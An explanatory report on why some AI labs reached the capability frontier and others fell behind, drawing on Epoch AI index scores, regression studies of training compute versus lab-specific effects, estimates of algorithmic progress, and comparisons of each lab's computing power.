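# Why some AI labs reached the frontier and others fell behind, and what that implies for governance

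## The frontier, the labs that have reached it, and six explanations

The AI frontier is the capability level of the best AI models available at a given date. A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, whose best model is at that level or within a few months of it. Most of these models are large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of it and are then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Building a frontier model takes specialised chips, a lot of money and people with the expertise, and few companies have done it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been at or near the frontier since 2024. Others came close and then fell behind, and some very rich companies have been behind for years.

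People who study the industry explain why some labs reached the frontier and others didn't with six factors: computing power, capital, talent, data, research culture and distribution. The relative importance of these factors matters to governments, because controlling the supply of chips gives a state more influence over who reaches the frontier if chips are decisive than if success depends on know-how held by a few hundred people.

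Two confusions complicate the debate. The first is between what makes a model good and what lets a company build it. A bigger training run improves a model, while a loan doesn't improve it directly but may make that run possible. The second is between what a lab needs to reach the frontier and what determines which lab leads. Every frontier lab has a large fleet of chips, but the one with the largest fleet need not have the best model.

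### Measuring the frontier

No single test tracks the frontier for long. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, tells models apart only while some of them fail it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

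expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

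A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so nobody decides by hand which tests are hard. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year, up from 6 points a year for earlier models. At the current rate of roughly 1.2 points a month, a lab seven points below the record is about six months behind.

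### The roster, 2020 to 2026

The regular ECI series starts with models from 2023, so the order for earlier years is based on release dates and model size. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and it was about ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind. DeepMind, then a separate company under Google's parent Alphabet, followed with Gopher in December 2021, and Google with PaLM in April 2022. Both were larger than GPT-3, but neither company released its model as a public product at the time. Meanwhile, a group of researchers had left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021.

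GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped the index for roughly a year, the longest lead on record by Epoch AI's calculation. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, a little over three months from December 2024. GPT-4 scored 126, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic's best model had reached 121, Google's 117 and Meta's 114.

Anthropic joined the frontier in February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, well within the measurement error. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was level by May. The leading labs' scores were unusually close that summer. The record was 130, and within two days in July, Meta released a model that scored 129 and the French company Mistral released one that scored 127.5.

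Then reasoning models arrived, and the record rose almost 13 points in the six months to December 2024. Labs without a reasoning model immediately fell behind. Among the outsiders, the Chinese company DeepSeek responded fastest with R1, which came within three points of o1 in January 2025. Elon Musk's xAI got within a point of the record in July 2025 but later slipped, as Meta already had, though both had plenty of chips. Google held the record twice that year, for 16 days in spring and 23 days in November and December. OpenAI retook it each time, then lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

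A model's lead is now short, but a lab's lead can last much longer because the leading lab often beats its own record. By Epoch AI's scores and release dates, OpenAI held first place on 1,020 of the 1,248 days between GPT-4's release and 13 August 2026. Anthropic held it on 189 days and Google on 39. No other lab held it during that period.

The pace was faster still in autumn 2026. In late October Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score of 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest the company had come to the record since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, about six points above the trend line of earlier reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In less than three weeks, and without any misstep by Google, Argon went from under three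 months behind the record to about seven. Ten days after Fable's release, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in the newsletter *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched its ECI score. Anthropic and OpenAI ended November level, and Google had also just released its next model, Gemini 4 Neon.

### How far behind each lab has been

The table shows how many months each lab was behind the record ECI score on three dates, with points converted to months at 14 points a year. The scores come from Epoch AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese companies.

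| Lab | 30 June 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 13 August 2026 | Best model by August 2026 (ECI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 | 0 | Claude Fable 5 (162) |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 1 | GPT-5.5 Pro (162) |
| Moonshot | no scored model | 8 | 4 | Kimi K3 (157) |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (157) |
| Alibaba | 7 | 9 | 5 | Qwen 3.8 Max (156) |
| xAI | 6 | 7 | 5 | Grok 4.6 (156) |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 7 | 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (155) |
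| Meta | 12 | 19 | 6 | Muse Spark 1.2 (155) |
| Z.ai | no comparable model | 10 | 9 | GLM-5.2 (152) |
| Mistral | 10 | 17 | 17 | Mistral Medium 3.5 (143) |

Differences of a month or two between neighbours mean little, because the 90% interval around a 2026 model's score usually extends two or three points either way, which is about two months of progress. If the frontier has sped up since the summer, a given gap in points now represents fewer months than it did before.

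Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Several of the Chinese labs in the table release open-weight models, so their true lags may be longer.

Other indices rank the labs differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, ranked Google seventh among the labs on 4 September, behind Meta, xAI (under the name SpaceXAI), Moonshot and Z.ai. Three weeks earlier, Google had been fourth on the ECI. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. The Artificial Analysis set includes office work and software agents, and labs have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the ECI but trailed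 Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. An index therefore favours Anthropic if it gives more weight to code and OpenAI if it gives more weight to mathematics.

Small choices about tests and settings can change which model ranks first. Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis index on 4 September. Days later Artificial Analysis upgraded one test and added another, and Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53. Fable 5.2 leads that index at maximum effort, but at the next setting down the leading models all score 62 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law, despite the model's weak software engineering.

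So the two leading labs are fairly clear, but third place depends on the source. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number for capability is an oversimplification. Such a number is precise enough for studying why some labs are a year behind, but not why one is a month ahead.

### Six factors, and how to tell them apart

The six factors overlap in practice. One way to separate them is to ask what a rival would have to take from a lab to end its lead.

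Compute is the chips a lab owns or rents, and the time it gets on them for training, experiments and serving customers. Capital is unspent money from investors, lenders, a parent company's profits or the lab's own sales. A lab can have capital but be unable to turn it into compute, because chip suppliers have sold out or a government forbids the sale. The compute explanation gains support if models get better as their training runs grow, whichever lab trains them. It loses support if a lab with far more chips trails a lab with fewer for years. Good evidence for the capital explanation would be several equally able teams of which only those with rich backers reach the frontier. A lab that got there on a fraction of its rivals' budget would be evidence against it.

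Talent is the skill and unwritten know-how that particular people take with them when they leave a lab. Research culture is how the organisation chooses which research to pursue, divides chips among teams and drops failing projects, and it remains when people leave. Either could produce a better training recipe, and departures help to show which one did. Talent looks like the stronger explanation if a group leaves and soon builds a frontier model elsewhere while the old lab stalls, and a weaker one if the old lab continues at the same pace. A reorganisation that leaves staff and hardware much as they were can test the effect of culture. A jump in results afterwards would support the culture explanation, while equal success at labs run in opposite ways would suggest that culture matters less.

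Data here means everything a model learns from, including text, code and reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically checked tasks on which a model trains by trial and error. It also includes the outputs of stronger models, from which a weaker model can learn by distillation. Every lab can copy the public web, so only data that rivals cannot get could explain a lead. The best evidence for this explanation would be a lab that excels only at the skills its private data covers.

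*Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a scorecard from around the start of the year by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, offers a counterargument. It ranked Anthropic first of five labs for model quality but last for data, and took this as fairly strong evidence that data matters less than people think. That is persuasive for search logs and social media posts, but less so for the training tasks that labs build or buy, which the ranking hardly covers.

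Distribution is the set of channels through which a lab's models reach users, such as an app, a search engine, a phone or a contract with a large employer. It overlaps with data when users' conversations become training material, because distribution then supplies the data. A lab that gained its users first and a better model afterwards would be evidence that distribution matters. Companies with billions of users and a trailing model count against this explanation.

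### Causes behind causes

Capital affects a model only indirectly, by buying the compute used to train it. The model then earns revenue, which buys more compute. Upstream causes like this, which work by securing another factor, are easy to miss. Among models trained with the same amount of compute, funding will seem to make no difference, even though it paid for that compute.

The loop has moved quickly at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The loop moves more slowly for labs that sell less, and China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

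Each link can also break. A lab may have cash but be unable to buy chips, a huge training run may produce a mediocre model, and a good model may attract few customers. Which link breaks gives some indication of which factor was scarce.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

About twenty labs have made a serious attempt at the frontier. With so few cases, quite different weightings of the six factors fit the record about equally well. FutureSearch's scorecard, for example, ranks five labs on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of research. A plain average of the ranks puts Google first, but the author gives talent and automation more weight and picks Anthropic, and the right weights can't be determined from the rankings.

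The factors also tend to occur together. Google has chips, profits, researchers, data and billions of users, so one cannot tell from its successes which of these mattered. A start-up usually lacks most of them.

The record also leaves out many failures. The Chinese start-up 01.AI released a model in November 2023 that scored 117, level with the Gemini model that Google released a month later. Epoch AI lists no 01.AI models after March 2024, and none from Stability AI, Baichuan or MosaicML after 2023. Few people study these companies, so a trait that seems to explain the winners' success, such as fine researchers or a healthy culture, may have been just as common among the labs that stopped appearing in the list. Failed training runs inside companies also seldom become public.

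Finally, success attracts the inputs that people then credit for it. Investors, chip suppliers and job applicants all prefer the leader, so by 2026 a leading lab has plenty of money, chips and talent. Dates help separate causes from effects. Anthropic drew level with GPT-4 in February 2024, after a year in which it spent $433 million on compute. The billions it spends now cannot explain how it reached the frontier, though they may explain why it has stayed there. Events that change one factor and leave the others nearly the same, such as a government banning a chip or a research team resigning together, are better evidence. Such events are rare, and each involves a particular lab with its own history.

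## Studies across hundreds of models: how much compute explains

Compute is the easiest of the six factors to study statistically, because outsiders can often estimate how much of it went into a model. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in its training run. A researcher who has the developer, training compute and score on the same test for several hundred models can estimate how much of the variation in scores is associated with compute and how much with the lab.

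A large study from a group at MIT attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but only about a third of the differences among models in general. The two figures measure different things, and the higher one depends heavily on which models count as the frontier.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

These studies build on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its training run grows. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, datasets and compute grow. A lab could therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve and forecast the loss of a larger run before paying for it.

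Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the loss L with this formula:

L = F + γ_N · N^(−θ_N) + γ_D · D^(−θ_D)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. F is a floor that no amount of training removes, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed budget, a lab that builds a larger model has to train it on less text. Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any extra compute into bigger models, but Hoffmann's group found that model size and text should grow in the same proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later researchers traced the earlier advice partly to experiments that were too small.

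A lab that switched to the new recipe got a better model from the same number of operations, as if it had trained with more compute. To account for this, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a third of the FLOP to reach a given level of performance, a run of 10^25 FLOP using it has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

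Extra compute brings diminishing returns. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that under Hoffmann's law a model needs about 90 times the compute to halve its error rate. The paper also explains why benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. To answer a question, a model must produce T correct tokens in a row. If the chance of getting each token right is e^(−L), with L now meaning the loss above the floor, the chance of getting them all right is e^(−LT). The score stays near zero while L is large, climbs quickly once L falls to about 1/T, and then flattens out near 100%.

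### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, assembled data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of performance is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with a correction for lucky guesses. They convert each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which turns the S-curve into a straight line. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 85% has log-odds of about 1.7. Then they fit this equation:

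log-odds = β₀ + β · log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- β · log₁₀(c) is the contribution of training compute, c.
- δ depends only on the period in which the model came out. It captures shared progress, meaning better methods that spread across the whole field.
- ν depends only on the developer. This is the lab effect, the "secret sauce" of the title.
- ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

There are three release periods, each nine months to a year long. Ten large developers each get their own value of ν, and the rest fall into groups by size, with ν set to zero for the small developers.

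The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. For a model at 50%, the odds rise from 1 to e^0.789 = 2.2, and the score becomes 2.2 / 3.2, or about 69%. The same increase takes a model from 85% to only about 93%, because the curve is flatter there.

The researchers use a Shapley decomposition to divide credit among the terms. If compute enters the equation first, it also gets credit for factors that accompany it, such as the skill of some labs that train large models, but if it enters last, it gets credit only for what the other terms can't explain. The Shapley method averages each term's credit over every possible order.

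By this measure, compute accounts for 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Lab effects account for 14–18%, shared progress for a few per cent, and 47% remains unexplained. Among the 122 models from the ten major developers, compute accounts for 45% and 36% remains unexplained.

### What the lab effects are worth

Dividing any term in the equation by 0.789 and raising ten to the result converts the term into a compute multiplier. DeepSeek's lab effect is 0.282, which gives 10^0.357, or 2.3. A DeepSeek model therefore scored about as well as a small developer's model with 2.3 times the compute. Microsoft's lab effect of 1.407 is equivalent to about 60 times the compute.

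| Developer | Lab effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 |

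This ranking looks nothing like the ranking at the frontier. Nvidia, Microsoft and 01.AI lead it, though none of them has held the record since GPT-4, and DeepSeek, which came close to matching o1, is last. This is probably because a high lab effect mostly reflects skill at making small models good. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, are small and were trained largely on synthetic text written by other models. Their compute figures leave out the compute that went into those other models, so the regression counts some of it as skill.

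The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the labs that matter most here, are too imprecise to use. Their standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. With the compute slope held fixed, the 95% interval for OpenAI ranges from one-fifth to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency. We cannot conclude from this study that OpenAI's methods were better or worse than Anthropic's.

Models from the same lab also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, period and developer, the model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as the model at the 10th, equivalent to the difference between scoring 50% and 78%. Some of the spread is real, since training runs sometimes disappoint and a lab may tune a model for something other than a knowledge test, but some is probably error in the compute figures.

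Each lab effect is also a single number covering the whole two and a half years. Suppose a lab invents a method and uses it for six months before rivals copy it. The gain shows up in ε for that lab's models at the time and later in δ for everyone, but only partly in ν. Yet six months of exclusive use is the sort of advantage that puts a lab in first place.

### Why the frontier figure is so much higher

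The 32% is a share of the differences among 809 models. Of these, 770 come from the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, and they derive from 211 base models. The researchers give each variant the compute of its base model. Compute therefore cannot explain why two variants of the same base model score differently, so those differences count toward the other terms.

The 80–90% is compute's share of a single model's performance. Mertens and colleagues add up what each term contributes to the scores of the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the compute level at which the count starts, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at a tiny model of about 10^18 FLOP, and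 a higher starting point would lower them.

The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% with 10^23.9 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% with 10^27.6, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The calculation goes as follows:

- Compute grew by 3.7 powers of ten, and 3.7 × 0.789 = 2.9.
- Shared progress added 0.7.
- The move from Meta's lab effect to OpenAI's added 0.3.
- The model term fell by 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than the regression would predict.

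On these numbers, compute alone accounts for more than all of the improvement at the frontier. Below the frontier, by contrast, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% needed about one-fiftieth as much compute at the end of the period as at the start. Lab effects and shared progress contributed about equally to that reduction.

### Which models count as the frontier

This result depends heavily on the choice of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 as the start and end points. Both were below the frontier when they were released. Llama 2 70B scores 114 on the ECI, well below the 126 of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 137, while OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scores 142. The regression leaves out o1 because it is a reasoning model.

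So the study compares a fairly small model with an unusually large one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. In this regression, a 13-fold increase adds about 0.9 to the log-odds, against 0.7 from shared progress. Compute would still account for most of the combined gain, but its share would be a little over half instead of nearly all.

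OpenAI has not published a compute figure for GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues took one from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that estimates the size of closed models. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1. As a check, the researchers also dropped all 16 models with such outside estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, and compute has a smaller but still clear lead, contributing 1.5 against 0.7 from shared progress.

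The study's compute slope is 0.467 for the 61 larger models from major developers, compared with 0.789 for the full sample. At the lower slope, ten times the compute lifts a score of 50% to only about 61%. The increase in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 then accounts for 1.7 points of log-odds, or about two thirds of the rise. This share may be too low, because errors in the compute figures flatten the slope, and the figures for large closed models are the least reliable. Still, the sample closest to the frontier supports the 80–90% figure less than the full sample does.

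### The choice of test

MMLU-Pro mostly tests knowledge, and larger models retain more facts. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. They used the 98th-percentile score at each level of pre-training compute to estimate what the best models achieve with that much compute. To check whether the relation holds over time, they fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

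On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the old curve's coverage of the newer models was within about two percentage points of the intended level. On hard mathematics, the newer models kept beating the curve. The researchers also estimated that, by the end of the period, the best small models, with 13 billion parameters, could reach about 94% on the mathematics test but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. These results support Mertens and colleagues on the test they chose, but also suggest that training methods matter more in mathematics, where much of the recent progress has come.

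Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same mathematics benchmark. Compute still dominated at the frontier, at 73–75%, but the spread in efficiency between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They guess that some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

Fogelson and colleagues point out that any test with a maximum score eventually hides the advantage of extra compute, because poorer labs' models also approach 100%. They describe two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One hands over short tasks and wants them done correctly, and before long a cheap model does this nearly as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, where the larger model keeps its lead. A study of scores on a fixed test can therefore understate the benefit of compute, even if its regression is sound.

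### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the biggest gap in the MIT study, because they have set the records since late 2024. The researchers left out ten, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while reasoning. Adding them made progress at the frontier appear somewhat less dependent on compute. It left the Shapley shares unchanged, but ten models among more than 800 can't shift an average much.

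Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses a curve of how scores rise with pre-training compute in OpenAI's GPT series to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely basis of o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On a test of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times what it had. In several other comparisons, including one between two of Anthropic's Claude models, the equivalent increase was again around tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The actual increase in training compute was probably under 20%.

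About half of Claude's gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model think for longer before it answered. The longer thinking also uses compute, but the lab or its customers pay for it each time someone uses the model. A tenfold gain in compute equivalent is about as large as everything the regression attributes to shared progress over its whole period. Reasoning made no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

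GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with the idea that compute determines how capable a model is. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, 13 points above GPT-4.5. That gap is nearly a year's progress at the current pace, but the two models came out within six months of each other.

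Compute remains important after 2024. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a lot of it, and labs need more to test new methods. But the evidence counts against using the size of a training run to predict how good a model will be. Extending the regression to reasoning models would require figures for the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering, and labs rarely publish either.

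### How fast methods improve

How much of AI progress compute explains depends on how fast methods improve. In the MIT regression, a model from the last period needed 7.5 times less compute to match one from the first. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year. Nearly all of the gain came between the first and second periods, since the coefficients for the second and third are almost the same, 0.702 and 0.692.

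Other studies have tried different ways to measure how much compute explains. The main obstacle is that newer models are usually also bigger, which makes the effect of compute hard to separate from that of release date. This is probably why adding training compute to release date explained no more than the date alone in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), an analysis of benchmark scores.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, separates the effect of compute from that of better methods by using families of models that share one training recipe and differ mainly in size. It models capability as C = k · ln(compute) + b, where k is the capability gained per unit of ln(compute) and b is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute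 needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Using k from the newest Llama family alone would give a factor of 20, so the result depends heavily on k.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the same idea to a different measure, the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, this length increased with compute along nearly the same straight line on logarithmic scales. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability.

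| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability |
|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold, converted to a yearly rate |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI, best guess including later training stages | about 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | about 60-fold |

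If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the lowest estimate, compute supplies about 60% of the growth in effective compute. If methods improve tenfold, the highest estimate, compute supplies about 40%. Ho and colleagues' estimate falls between these shares. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3 of that. But their range for this figure, 0.1 to 0.5, is wide enough that compute could be either the main driver or a minor one.

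The MIRI figure is the hardest to compare with the rest because it describes how easily followers catch up. A follower can learn from the leader's published work and train on the outputs of the leader's models, so matching an old capability is easier than reaching a new one. The slower rates are probably the better guide for a lab trying to reach the frontier.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the estimates still differed by an order of magnitude in October 2026. Most of them also cover the later stages of training poorly, and many assume that all labs are equally efficient at any one time, an assumption the MIT study contradicts.

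### Methods that need scale

All these estimates treat compute and methods as separate, which Gundlach and colleagues doubt. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, the researchers trained small models and removed the improvements of those years one at a time. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

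Much more came from switching from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In these experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. The researchers extended the trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was well below that of the largest runs. At that scale, the move to Transformers and Hoffmann's correction to the balance of model size and training text explained 88% of the logarithm of the gains they could account for.

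If this is right, a lab with more compute also gets more out of the same published idea, and some gains that seem to come from better methods actually come from larger runs. A serious weakness in the evidence is that the biggest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusion is about runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI agrees that scale matters but gives much of the credit for recent gains to better training data, which these experiments did not test.

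The MIT study only weakly tests whether methods increasingly favoured scale. If they did, the compute slope should get steeper over time. Mertens and colleagues found slopes 0.13 and 0.16 higher in the later periods, but the standard errors were larger than these differences.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need chips. Long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency is proportional to growth in experimental compute, so halving the growth of a lab's experimental compute would eventually halve its rate of algorithmic progress. The researchers assumed this relationship partly because it is simple, and it excludes progress that comes only from more or better researchers. Their data on two families of AI models fit it, but would also fit other theoretical models.

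Ideas also spread between labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information among the channels. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs followed o1 with reasoning models of their own. When labs copy methods this quickly, the whole field improves, and differences in compute between labs become more visible.

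### From models to companies

Regressions like these take each lab's compute as given. The MIT equation has no term for investors, cloud contracts, chip supply or a parent company's profits. Its results therefore don't show whether capital or talent decides who reaches the frontier, since investors may give money to the labs with the best-known researchers.

The lab effect combines several factors. Mertens and colleagues mention fine-tuning methods, good datasets, stronger models used as teachers and engineering skill as possible sources. Among the six explanations, these belong to data, talent and research culture, and the regression cannot separate their effects.

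The compute figure also covers only the run that produced the model, leaving out the failed runs and the thousands of small experiments that taught the lab how to train it. If Whitfill and colleagues are right about experiments, some of a lab's apparent skill comes from compute it used earlier. Testing that would require data on each lab's total computing power, as well as the size of its best-known training runs.

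## Comparing the labs' computing power, money and staff

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power of five American labs, including the part they use to serve customers.

### How much compute each lab uses

The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of 8-bit calculations per second. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit compares peak speeds, so it doesn't reflect differences in memory and networking or the time that chips sit idle.

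| Lab | End of 2024 (millions) | End of 2025 (millions) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX bought. A second run of Epoch AI's model puts SpaceXAI at 0.64 million, which does not change the labs' ranking. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error.

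Some intervals are much wider than others because the labs disclose different things. OpenAI has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips by assuming that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, since OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts. A check based instead on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 gives 1.64 million.

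The estimate for Anthropic relies on a leaked memo from its rival OpenAI, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had got as many chips per dollar as OpenAI, it would have had about 0.73 million H100-equivalents, which is below the bottom of the estimate's interval. That seems too low, since the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic alone held about 470,000, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere. Its chips were probably cheaper than OpenAI's, and much of its growth may have come late in the year.

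The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab involve the most guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half, because businesses use Gemini through Google's cloud, and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind's models 46% of Google's compute, though anything from a third to two thirds is plausible. Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running. Epoch AI assumes that half served its AI lab and the rest were used to select posts and adverts for its social networks, an assumption it calls "pretty rough".

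The estimate of SpaceXAI's computing power has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published chip counts for its two Colossus sites in Memphis, and satellite images help date their expansion.

### Owning chips and using them

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a lab can use. At the end of 2025, Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but Google's own lab probably had slightly less than OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that time, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google and, since 2026, also from SpaceX.

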